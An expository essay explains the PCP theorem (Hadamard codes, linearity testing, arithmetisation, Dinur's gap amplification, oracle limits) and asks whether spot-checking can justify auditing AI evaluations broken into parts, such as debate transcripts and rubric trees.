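# Probabilistically checkable proofs and the spot-checking of AI evaluations broken into parts

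## What would it mean to spot-check an evaluation that has been broken into parts?

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written in a redundant format that makes errors easy to find. A reader who checks only a few randomly chosen places will reject a false claim with high probability. In 1992 computer scientists proved that a machine can rewrite any proof in a formal system of logic into this format without making it vastly longer. This result, the PCP theorem, is among the best known in complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires.

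People who work on AI oversight face a similar problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a language model that is learning to draft legal contracts. The training needs labels, which are verdicts on finished contracts, and a contract deserves a good label only if every passage is right. Paying a lawyer to read all of a long contract for one label is far too expensive. Scalable oversight is the general question of how a weak verifier can check what a more powerful AI system has computed. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) were still working on it in October 2026, in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

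Debate and amplification, both proposed in 2018, break a hard judgement into pieces small enough for a person to judge one at a time. There may be thousands of pieces, so we might want to check a few at random and trust the rest. Whether the PCP theorem justifies this depends on what the pieces are and how they are connected.

### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents, which may be copies of one model, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction that might be, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

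Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of every possible point and counterpoint, far too big to read, and the transcript is a single path down that tree. Irving and colleagues argue that the path two strong opponents settle on is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some idea of who plays better. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

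A transcript can be too long to read carefully. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question a debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about log *n* places in the transcript, where *n* is the length of the question. In that protocol, one of the debaters picks the places, and nothing is chosen at random.

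*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method based on delegation instead of rivalry. A person faces a question Q that is too hard to answer directly, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. The person thinks of a helpful sub-question Q₁, and a copy of the model supplies an answer A₁. After *k* sub-questions, the person writes an answer A to the original question. The record is the list (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q*ₖ*, A*ₖ*, A). The model then learns to produce A directly from Q, so the copies that help with the next batch of questions are slightly better. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the answers of an enormous team of such people, each delegating to others.

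The evidence for this in 2018 came from five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm replacing the person. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues concede that these experiments do not show whether people can decompose questions of real interest. Each round of training also expands only one level of the tree, and the finished model need not follow the tree when it reasons, so anyone who wants to audit the tree must first have the model write it out.

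The full delegation forms an evaluation tree. The root is the question somebody cares about, and the leaves are sub-questions simple enough to answer without further help. At each point in between, a rule called an aggregator combines the answers below into the answer above. In amplification, the aggregator is a person's judgement.

People who evaluate language models already use simpler trees. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a move from single overall scores to criteria that a judge assesses separately. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) groups such criteria into a tree, where a judge model marks each leaf as satisfied or not. The usual aggregator is a weighted sum, but Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) object in *ExecRubrics* that a sum works badly when one failure should override everything else. The choice of aggregator matters a great deal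 to an auditor, because a wrong leaf that barely changes an evenly weighted sum over a thousand criteria can reverse the verdict if every criterion must hold.

### The PCP theorem

*The PCP Theorem and Hardness of Approximation* (O'Donnell, 2005) plainly sets out the terms complexity theorists use for this kind of audit. Somebody states a claim, and an untrusted prover writes a proof of it in an agreed format. An honest but limited verifier examines the claim and the proof, then accepts or rejects. The system has completeness if, for every true claim, the prover can write a proof that the verifier accepts. It has soundness if the verifier rejects every false claim no matter what the prover writes, or, when the verifier relies on chance, rejects it with high probability. The verifier makes a query each time it reads one place in the proof. Spot-checking means making only a few queries, chosen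 at random.

In oversight, the prover is the AI model and the verifier is a person or a weaker system. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can have more than one role. Chen and colleagues treat human judgements as defining what is correct, and their verifier is an algorithm that asks for a few of these judgements. In other setups, the human is the verifier and may carry out a check wrongly. A guarantee that takes every human answer as correct by definition gives little assurance when the human verifier makes mistakes.

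The theorem itself concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length *n*. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, gives an example close to ordinary mathematics: does this statement have a proof *n* bits long? The certificate is simply the proof, and the usual way to check it is to read all of it. The PCP theorem establishes that, with a suitable certificate, the verifier can read almost none of it:

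NP = PCP[O(log *n*), O(1)]

The first quantity in the brackets is the number of coin tosses that the verifier may use, and the second is the number of bits of the proof that it may read. O(log *n*) means at most some constant times the logarithm of *n*. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explain that using so few coin tosses keeps the proof to a manageable length. Suppose the claim is 1,000 bits long and the verifier tosses 20 coins, about twice the logarithm of 1,000 to base 2. The tosses have about a million possible outcomes, each of which sends the verifier to a handful of places in the proof. The verifier can therefore read at most a few million different places, and a longer proof would contain parts that it never reads.

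O(1) means that the number of bits the verifier reads does not grow with *n*. O'Donnell suggests thinking of it as 100, and later work reduced it to essentially three. Every true claim has a proof that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects any purported proof of a false claim with probability at least one half.

The theorem reduces how much of a proof the verifier reads. Enthusiasts sometimes present it as a way to check proofs quickly, but O'Donnell points out that the verifier must still read the claim and compute where to look, which can take longer than checking the original proof would have. Reading less suits oversight, where a person's attention is scarce and computing is comparatively plentiful.

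Other conditions suit an evaluation broken into parts less well. The proof must be fixed before the verifier makes its random choices, because a prover who hears the questions first can tailor the answers. Arora also warns that the original proof must be in a formal axiomatic system, "since computers do not understand English". That reason is dated, but the requirement still holds because the rewriting starts from a mechanical rule for what makes a step correct, and nobody has such a rule for whether a contract clause is fair.

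*Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (Sudan, 2009) traces the idea behind the PCP theorem to cryptography and interactive proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, independently, Babai introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, the verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished text. Ben-Or and colleagues added a version with two provers who cannot confer, so the verifier can ask them about related facts and catch inconsistencies. Fortnow and colleagues then observed that a table of answers prepared in advance could replace the provers. Such a table is in effect a written proof from which the verifier reads selected entries.

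In 1991, Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy discovered that the existence of verifiers that use few coins and read few bits implies that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. This link led researchers to reduce both numbers. The 1991 verifier needed on the order of log *n* · log log *n* of each. Arora and Safra named the class PCP and proved that NP = PCP[O(log *n*), O(log *n*)] in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (1998), the journal version of a 1992 paper. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy soon cut the number of bits read to a constant. They relied heavily on Arora and Safra's paper, which was then still unpublished, so both groups get credit for the theorem. The first proof may have run to 100 pages, and Dinur found one of about a dozen pages in 2005.

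### One false leaf among ten thousand

A small calculation shows how much the format matters. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting primes, which also works well as an evaluation tree. Suppose the task is to count the primes up to 10,000. The tree repeatedly splits the range in half until each leaf covers a single number, which the model marks as prime or not, and the aggregator adds up the results. The right answer is 1,229. If the model gets every leaf right except 9,991, which it marks as prime although it is 97 × 103, the root comes out at 1,230 even though every addition is correct.

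An auditor tests 100 different leaves, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes 9,991 is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, so 99% of such audits find nothing wrong with a tree whose conclusion is false. The chance of finding the bad leaf grows only in proportion to the number of leaves tested. To find it with probability 95%, the auditor must test 9,500 leaves, and it would be simpler to recount the primes.

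Spot-checking is difficult here because the errors can be rare, not because the tree is large. If 100 of the 10,000 leaves were false, about 300 checks would find at least one of them with probability 95%. But a prover who wants to mislead has no reason to include 100 false leaves when one is enough.

Ordinary mathematical proofs have the same weakness. Sudan recalls the trick proofs that 1 = 2, which hide a single subtle error among valid steps. The formal counterpart is a logical formula made of *n* clauses, all of which must hold. Some formulas cannot be satisfied by any assignment of true and false to their variables, even though some assignment satisfies every clause except one. A verifier who tests one clause of that assignment at random finds the failure with probability only about 1/*n*, so a longer formula needs proportionally more checks.

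In a proof that follows the PCP format, by contrast, each check rejects a false claim with probability at least one half, so five independent checks all miss it with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The verifier therefore rejects a false claim with probability at least about 97%. At about three bits per check, it reads about fifteen bits in total, whether the original proof had ten thousand steps or ten million. O'Donnell repeats the check 100 times, which reduces the probability of accepting a false claim to at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

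In this second case, the verifier learns that the text is not a correct proof without finding the step that went wrong. That is enough to reject the claim but not to repair the argument.

A debate transcript or an evaluation tree, as a model would normally write it, is not in the PCP format. Many of its steps also rest on human judgement, and Chen and colleagues note that the classical results do not carry over directly to human judgement. It may still have features that serve some of the same purposes, such as a conclusion that holds even if a few answers are wrong, or an opponent with a reason to point out the error. What must be true of the transcript, the aggregator and the judge for an auditor to be justified in using the calculation with five checks rather than the one with 9,500?

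## How can a proof be written so that a single error shows up in most places?

The false leaf in the prime-counting tree is hard to find because it is only one leaf in ten thousand. Copying every leaf a hundred times would not help, since the false one would still make up the same share of the text. Copying only the false leaf would help, but as Arora points out, a dishonest prover can hand over a text that leaves the copies out, so the format has to expose the error whether or not the prover cooperates.

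Complexity theorists know two ways to write such a proof. In the older, algebraic method, the prover writes its data in a redundant code and the verifier checks random combinations of the data. The newer method repeatedly rewrites the list of checks until every attempted proof of a false claim fails at least a fixed share of them.

### The Hadamard code

The Hadamard code encodes a 10-bit message as a codeword of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits, one for each way to select some, all or none of the message's bits. Each bit of the codeword is 1 if the selected message bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number.

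A message of three bits has only eight selections, so its codeword fits on a line. Here are the codewords of 101 and 100, two messages that differ only in the third bit:

| Selected bits | none | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd, 3rd | 1st | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 2nd | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Message 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The codewords differ in four of their eight places, those where the selection includes the third bit. Likewise, changing one bit of a 10-bit message changes 512 of the 1,024 bits in its codeword, because half of all selections include any given bit.

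Changing several message bits at once also changes exactly 512 codeword bits. The lecture notes *NP ⊆ PCP(poly(n), O(1))* prove this by picking one of the changed message bits and pairing each selection with the one that differs only in whether it includes that bit. Adding or removing that bit switches whether the original and new codewords agree, so they disagree on exactly one selection in each pair.

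The distance between two texts of equal length is the share of places in which they differ. Any two different Hadamard codewords are at distance 1/2. If a damaged text is at distance less than 1/4 from some codeword, no other codeword is that close, so the text can be matched to a single message.

### Testing a table that an untrusted prover wrote

A cheating prover can write a table that isn't a codeword. Only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables of 1,024 bits are codewords. The verifier needs a way to tell whether a table is close to a codeword while reading only a small part of the table.

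Codewords have a property that makes this possible. Write a selection *x* as a string of 10 bits, with a 1 for each message bit it includes, and let *f*(*x*) be the table's entry for it. Add bits modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, and add selections position by position. A message bit that belongs to both *x* and *y* then drops out of *x* + *y*, and it also cancels out of *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). Every codeword therefore satisfies

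*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

for all *x* and *y*. Functions with this property are called linear, and the linear functions are exactly the Hadamard codewords.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld turned the equation into a test. The verifier picks *x* and *y* at random, reads the three entries, and rejects if the equation fails. A codeword always passes. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved that the test rejects any other table with probability at least equal to the fraction of places where the table differs from the nearest codeword. If a table differs from every codeword in at least 10% of its places, at least one of 30 tests will reject it with probability above 95%. The 30 tests read 90 bits in total, regardless of the table's size.

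This outline of the proof follows Wu, in *Probabilistically checkable proofs (II)*. Each linear function gets a score equal to the share of places where it agrees with the prover's table minus the share where it disagrees. By Fourier analysis, the squares of these scores add up to 1, and their cubes add up to the test's pass rate minus its failure rate. If the failure rate is ε, the cubes add up to 1 − 2ε. This sum is at most the largest score times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest score. The linear function nearest the table has the largest score, which is 1 − 2δ if its distance from the table is δ. So 1 − 2ε ≤ 1 − 2δ, which means that ε is at least δ.

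A test of this kind can be more likely to pass a table that is further from linear. Bellare and colleagues describe an example, due to Coppersmith, that uses a different number system in place of bits. The function rounds one of its inputs to the nearest multiple of three. It disagrees with every linear function in two-thirds of places, yet the test rejects it with probability only 2/9, compared with at least 3/8 for any function that disagrees with its closest linear function in a quarter of places. Any guarantee that a few local checks give about a whole text has to be proved for each test and each code.

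Even with bits, a table that passes the test can still contain errors. If the prover writes a correct codeword and then flips one entry, the test catches the error only when it reads that entry, which happens about 3 times in 1,024. A verifier that later reads that entry would get a wrong value.

To learn the value at a place *a*, the verifier uses self-correction. It picks a random *y*, reads *f*(*y*) and *f*(*y* + *a*), and adds them, rather than reading *f*(*a*) directly. In a true codeword the sum equals *f*(*a*). Each of the two places, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the table, so the prover gains nothing by damaging particular entries. If a share ε of the table is wrong, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2ε. With 1% of entries damaged, the verifier gets the right value at least 98% of the time, even when the entry at *a* is damaged.

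### Turning logic into equations

The prover can still encode false data perfectly, because the test and the self-correction only ensure that the verifier is dealing with one definite message. To check whether that message supports the claim, the verifier needs the claim in a form that suits the code. Arithmetisation puts it in that form by replacing logical steps with polynomial equations.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose a deed is valid if somebody signed it and either a witness or a notary was present. With *s*, *w* and *v* for the three facts, and two new variables *g* and *h* for the intermediate results, the rule becomes

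*g* = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *v*),  *h* = *sg*,  *h* = 1.

If neither a witness nor a notary was present, the first equation makes *g* zero, the second makes *h* zero, and the third fails. A longer rule needs one new variable and one equation for each "and" or "or", but no equation multiplies more than two variables. Such equations are called quadratic.

Wu uses this translation in *PCP (i)* to show that solving systems of quadratic equations is NP-complete, meaning that a machine can efficiently turn any question in NP into the question of whether some quadratic system has a solution. For example, the claim that a statement has a formal proof of a given length becomes the claim that a particular system has a solution. The prover's data are the values of the unknowns.

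If the prover's values satisfy all the equations but one, testing single equations at random works no better than testing the leaves of the prime-counting tree. The verifier can instead toss a coin for each equation and add together, modulo 2, the equations whose coins land heads. The sum is false exactly when it includes an odd number of false equations, which happens exactly half the time whether one equation is false or several are.

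Taking random sums of the equations uses the Hadamard code again. The message is now the list of violations, with a 1 for each violated equation and a 0 for each satisfied one. Each sum corresponds to one entry of the codeword. A single 1 in the message changes half the entries, so a single violated equation shows up in half of all the possible combined checks.

### A complete proof that is far too long

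To check a combined equation, the verifier needs the sum of some of the prover's values and the sum of some products of two values. Wu's exponential-size PCP consists of two tables that contain all such sums: the Hadamard codeword of the *n* values *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and the Hadamard codeword of the *n*² products *xᵢxⱼ*. The verifier then needs only one entry from each table to check a combined equation, however many terms it has.

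The verifier runs three tests:

1. It runs the linearity test on both tables, to make sure that each is close to a codeword.
2. It checks that the second table encodes the products of the values in the first. Multiplying (*x*₁ + *x*₃) by (*x*₂ + *x*₅) gives *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₅ + *x*₃*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₅, so the product of two entries in the first table must equal a particular entry in the second. The verifier tries this for two random entries. If the second table encodes anything other than the right products, the check fails with probability at least 1/4, a figure that *the PCP Theorem in Lean*, a plan for a computer-checked proof, derives step by step.
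3. It adds up a random set of the equations and checks the result, which fails with probability 1/2 if the encoded values violate any equation.

The second and third tests read some entries at positions that are not uniformly random, and the verifier uses self-correction for those entries. In one pass through all three tests, the verifier reads 14 bits: six for linearity, four for the products and four for the combined equation.

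The figures above imply that each pass rejects a false claim with probability at least 5%. If either table is at distance 5% or more from every codeword, the linearity test rejects with probability at least 5%. If both are closer than that, damaged entries spoil each of the other two tests with probability at most 20%. The product test therefore catches a wrong second table with probability at least 25% − 20% = 5%. If the products are right, the values must violate some equation, because a false claim means the system has no solution. The third test catches that with probability at least 50% − 20% = 30%. Running 14 passes, which read 196 bits in all, rejects a false claim with probability above one half. These numbers don't depend on the number of equations or unknowns.

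This is a PCP for every question in NP, but the proof is too long to write down. Even with ten unknowns, the second table encodes 100 products and has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰ bits. The PCP theorem requires a proof of manageable length, so it needs a more compact code than the Hadamard code.

### Shorter codes from polynomials

The Hadamard code is long partly because it uses only the numbers 0 and 1. Polynomials over a larger field give much shorter encodings. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the whole numbers modulo the prime 10,007 form a field with 10,007 elements.

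A polynomial of degree *d* over any field has at most *d* roots unless it is zero everywhere. If two different polynomials have degree at most 100, their difference also has degree at most 100 and is not zero everywhere. The two polynomials therefore agree on at most 100 of the 10,007 points and disagree on at least 99% of them.

The Schwartz–Zippel bound extends this to polynomials in several variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most *d* agree on at most a fraction *d*/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the smallest case, the Hadamard code, the codewords are polynomials of degree 1 over a field of two elements, so any two different codewords agree on at most half the points.

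A message of 101 numbers can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 100. The polynomial's 10,007 values form the codeword, which is about a hundred times as long as the message, and any two different codewords differ in at least 99% of their places. The Hadamard codeword for a 101-bit message would have 2¹⁰¹ entries, and two such codewords would differ in only half their places.

The same bound gives a way to combine equations with fewer coin tosses. Wu, in *Probabilistically checkable proofs (III)*, picks one random field element *r* and multiplies the first equation by *r*, the second by *r*², and so on, before adding them up. Suppose there are 100 equations and the prover's values violate one of them. The combined error is then a nonzero polynomial in *r* of degree at most 100, so it vanishes for at most 100 values of *r*. In the field of 10,007 elements, the combined equation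 is therefore false for at least 99% of the choices of *r*. The verifier needs about 14 coin tosses to pick *r*, whereas adding up a random subset would take 100. As in any PCP, the prover must fix its values before the verifier picks *r*.

Testing is harder than it was for the Hadamard code. Any 101 values fit some polynomial of degree at most 100, so a verifier who reads only 101 entries can't tell a codeword from random numbers. Using several variables solves this by keeping the degree low. For example, a message of 10,000 numbers fills a four-dimensional grid with ten positions along each dimension. A polynomial in four variables can take those values on the grid with degree at most 9 in each variable, or 36 in total. Over the field of whole numbers modulo 101, its table has 101⁴ entries, or about 104 million, and the tables for two different messages disagree in at least 64% of places.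 A Hadamard codeword for a message of even 10,000 bits would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Along any straight line, a polynomial in four variables becomes a polynomial in one variable of no higher degree. The verifier asks the prover for a second table that lists the one-variable polynomial for every line. It then picks a random line and a random point on that line and checks that the two tables agree there. Arora reports that if the field is large compared with the degree and the main table is at distance δ from every low-degree polynomial, the check fails with probability at least δ/2 or 10%, whichever is smaller.

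This low-degree test reads only one entry from each table, but the second entry is a list of coefficients that gets longer as the message grows. The PCP theorem allows the verifier to read only a fixed number of bits. Earlier algebraic proofs handled this by nesting one proof inside another, which made them long and difficult to teach. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, encode the coefficients so that the verifier can test them by reading a fixed number of bits, without nesting. Their instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover each fit on about a page. They have also implemented the construction in Python, and the proof has a computer-checked version in Lean.

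### Dinur's gap amplification

The second route to the theorem starts with a list of constraints, each involving two variables. An example is colouring a map with three colours so that regions sharing a border get different ones. If four regions all border each other, two of them must have the same colour, so even the best colouring violates one of the six constraints between them.

Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, gives a method for raising this unavoidable share of violations, which is 1/6 for the four regions. The share is zero if some assignment satisfies every constraint. Otherwise it is at least 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of constraints, and it can be that small. Each round of Dinur's method transforms the system into a new one, at least doubling a nonzero share until it reaches a constant α that does not depend on *m*. A system that has a solution still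 has one after every round.

Testing more constraints would also raise the chance of finding a violation, but Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006) explain in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* that this takes too much randomness. Each independent test needs fresh coin tosses, and the new system has one constraint for each possible outcome of the tosses. Testing *k* constraints at a time therefore turns *m* constraints into *mᵏ*. To raise the share of violated constraints from 1/*m* to a constant this way, *k* would have to be about as large as *m*, which would make the system astronomically large. Dinur gets a similar effect by testing constraints that lie close together, because choosing a neighbour takes far fewer coin tosses than choosing a constraint from the whole system.

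Each round has three stages, the first of which prepares the system. Dinur replaces each variable with several copies, one for each constraint in which it appears, and adds constraints that require the copies to be equal. Unlike in the copying that failed at the start, these constraints link the copies in a highly connected network called an expander, so a prover who gives different values to copies of the same variable violates many of the constraints. Dinur also adds links that impose no requirement but make the whole system an expander, so that a random walk through it soon spreads out.

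The second stage, powering, increases the share of violated constraints. Each variable's entry lists its own value and its "opinion" of the values of all variables within about *t*/2 steps, where *t* is a fixed number. Each walk of *t* steps gets a new constraint, which compares the entries at the two ends of the walk. The constraint holds only if the opinions agree wherever they overlap and satisfy all the original constraints they cover. One violated constraint in the old system affects many walks in the new one. Dinur proves that the violated share goes up by a factor of about √*t*, until it reaches a level that depends only on *t* and other constants. This is true even if the prover fills in the opinions inconsistently.

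The drawback is that the entries become very large. If each variable had three neighbours and *t* were 4, there would be 27 times as many constraints, and each entry could list nine values. With three colours, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 possible entries instead of three. A few more rounds would make the entries too long to read.

The third stage therefore replaces each constraint on large entries with a set of constraints on small ones, by giving it a small PCP of its own. The constraint's size does not grow with *m*, so even a very inefficient code such as the Hadamard code can be used. The table shows what each stage does, where *d* is the number of constraints on each variable after the first stage and *K* is the number of values a variable can take.

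| Stage | Unavoidable share of violations | Number of constraints | Possible values of a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | falls by at most a constant factor | grows by a constant factor | *K*, as before |
| Powering | rises by a factor of about √*t* | grows by a factor of *d* to the power *t* − 1 | up to *K* to the power *d*^(*t*/2), for even *t* |
| Shrinking the entries | falls by at most a constant factor | grows by a constant factor that depends on *t* | 8 |

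The losses in the first and third stages do not depend on *t*. Dinur can therefore choose a *t* large enough that the gain from powering outweighs both losses and leaves a net gain of a factor of two. *t* stays the same in every round, so each round multiplies the size of the system by at most some constant *C*.

A system with a million constraints needs at most about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. In general, a system with *m* constraints needs about log₂ *m* rounds, which multiply its size by *C* to the power log₂ *m*, or *m* to the power log₂ *C*. If *C* were 8, this factor would be *m*³, and the final system would have about *m*⁴ constraints. That is polynomial, as the theorem requires, but a million constraints would become 10²⁴.

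Dinur also obtained much shorter proofs by starting from an existing algebraic construction in which the violated share was already fairly large, so only about log log *n* rounds were needed. The resulting proof is longer than the original by a factor of only a power of log *n*. Its verifier misses a false claim with a constant probability that may be close to 1. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, reduced this probability to any constant above zero, with a proof still nearly as short as the original and a verifier that reads only two entries.

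After the last round, the proof is an assignment of values to the variables of the final system. The verifier picks one constraint at random and reads the two values it involves. If the original system has no solution, every assignment violates at least a fraction α of the final constraints, so the verifier rejects with probability at least α. Repeating the check a fixed number of times raises this probability to one half.

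### What both routes need

An auditor who wants to rely on a handful of random checks, as the PCP theorem allows, needs three things:

1. A code with large distance. Two different sets of data must differ in a large share of the places where the verifier might look. An ordinary list of answers lacks this property, because changing one answer changes one place.

2. A local test that enforces the code on an untrusted writer. A prover who can fill in the table freely may write something that is not close to any codeword, with entries that suit each check separately but do not come from one set of data. The test has to come with a proof that a text far from every codeword will often fail, and Coppersmith's example shows why passing most of the local checks is not enough by itself.

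3. A checking rule that is fully written down. The algebraic route turns the rule for a correct step into equations and then adds those equations together, so the verifier must know every coefficient. Dinur's route starts from an explicit list of constraints and, in each round, builds new ones out of their written form. Being able to ask whether one particular step is correct, and to get a reliable answer, does not supply the coefficients or the list.

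## Why does the theorem break down when steps depend on human judgement?

A lawyer may be able to tell whether a contract clause is fair without being able to write down a rule for fairness. Researchers model such a person as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as a function *O* that takes an *n*-bit question and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The judge and the debaters are ordinary algorithms that can send questions to *O*. Chen and colleagues use the same model for an external database such as the web.

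An evaluation tree then becomes a computation with some steps unknown to the auditor. If the aggregators are written rules, the auditor knows them, and the only unknown steps are at the leaves, where the computation queries *O*. In amplification, people also do the aggregating, so every node has an unknown step.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle. Fortnow observed in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that nearly all the results of the previous two decades relativised. The exceptions, including the PCP theorem, came from the study of interactive proofs.

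### Where arithmetisation stops

In arithmetisation, the product *ab* stands for "*a* and *b*", but it also has a value when *a* and *b* are numbers other than 0 and 1. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 8, the product is 40. The algebraic proofs of the PCP theorem depend on these extra values, because the verifier tests polynomials at field points, almost all of which have coordinates other than 0 and 1.

Now suppose that a step consists of asking the lawyer. To keep the example small, let a question have only two bits: whether the clause limits the supplier's liability, and whether the customer is a private individual. The lawyer's opinions then amount to four answers, *f*(0,0), *f*(0,1), *f*(1,0) and *f*(1,1). Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable takes these four values:

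*f*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) *f*(0,0) + (1 − *x*)*y* *f*(0,1) + *x*(1 − *y*) *f*(1,0) + *xy* *f*(1,1)

At the point (5, 8) it equals

28 *f*(0,0) − 32 *f*(0,1) − 35 *f*(1,0) + 40 *f*(1,1).

No clause corresponds to (5, 8), so the verifier can't ask the lawyer about it. It can calculate the value from the real answers, but it needs all four because none of the coefficients is zero. If questions were 300 bits long, it would need up to 2³⁰⁰ answers. For "and", the verifier can multiply 5 by 8 instead, but only because somebody knows the formula.

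The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it. Making the lawyer answer nonsense questions wouldn't help either, because the answers would all have to come from one low-degree polynomial, and made-up answers almost certainly wouldn't.

Fortnow gives evidence that the algebra causes the trouble. By a related theorem, IP = PSPACE, a verifier who questions a single prover can check the answer to any question that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. That theorem doesn't relativise either, but Fortnow shows that it holds for oracles that also give the right values at field points.

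Dinur's method does not need a large field, but each of its constraints can involve only two variables. The constraint "this bit is the lawyer's answer to this question" involves every bit of the question, and splitting it into smaller constraints requires describing how the lawyer reaches the answer.

Engineers who build cryptographic proofs have this problem with hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) considers a proof that applying a hash function *n* times to some secret input gives a certain output. Engineers write out the function's circuit *n* times instead of treating it as a black box, so the amount of computation depends on the circuit's size. They have designed hash functions with small circuits to reduce this work. They can't do the same for a lawyer's judgement,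 because nobody can write it out as a circuit.

### Why no other method works in general

Theorists have shown that no other technique can handle oracles in general. The main argument is short enough to give here, using a contract as the example.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is good only if the lawyer would approve every one. The verifier may read a proof or converse with a prover, and it must accept a good contract with probability at least 2/3 and a bad one with probability at most 1/3. If the lawyer disapproved of just clause 417, an otherwise good contract would be bad, but a dishonest prover could send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send for a good one. The verifier can tell the two cases apart only by asking the lawyer about clause 417, so it must ask about that clause with probability at least 1/3. The same is true of every other clause, so the verifier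 must ask about at least 333 clauses on average.

Changing the format of the proof doesn't help here. Even with a redundant code, the prover can encode the one false answer as carefully as the 999 true ones.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses an argument of this kind against interactive proofs. The hard question is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the *n*-bit questions. A computer needs little memory to count the yes answers, so the problem is in PSPACE, but changing any one answer changes the result. For *n* = 20 there are about a million questions, so a verifier that asks 1,000 of them has, on average, about a 0.1% chance of asking the one whose answer has changed. The paper proves that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers. It also proves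 a similar result for several provers who cannot confer.

Fortnow constructed an oracle for which, however large the fixed number *k* is, some problems in NP have no PCP whose verifier reads at most *nᵏ* bits of the proof. This holds even if the verifier may toss any polynomial number of coins. The limit of *nᵏ* bits is far more generous than the constant number in the PCP theorem. The claim that such a verifier cannot check is that the oracle answers yes to at least one question of length *n*²*ᵏ*. An obvious proof is the question itself, but it is too long for the verifier to read in full.

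With *k* = 1 and *n* = 10, for example, the question has 100 bits and the verifier reads 10 bits of the proof. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, those 10 bits can take only 1,024 values. If the verifier asks the oracle 1,000 questions for each value, all possible proofs together can lead it to only about a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions. If the only question with a yes answer is among the rest, the prover cannot direct the verifier to it.

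Chiesa and Liu asked how much a PCP could reduce the verifier's work when the oracle is random. Without an oracle, the verifier's running time grows only with the length of the claim and the logarithm of *t*, the number of steps in the computation. With a random oracle, for any *t* from about *n* up to nearly 2*ⁿ*, some computations of *t* steps have no PCP whose verifier runs in o(*t*) time, meaning time that grows more slowly than *t*. For computations that start from a certificate, a verifier may need to read on the order of *t* bits of the proof even if it can run for much longer than *t* steps.

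The hard example for the first result is a chain. The computation starts with a string of *n* bits, asks the oracle *n* questions about it, and joins the one-bit answers to form the next string. It does this *t*/*n* times, and the claim is that the last string is *y*. Changing the answers at one link can change the last string, so, as with the clauses of the contract, the verifier must examine each link with probability at least 1/3. Changing the answers at one step can likewise change the result of an evaluation in which each sub-question depends on the previous answers.

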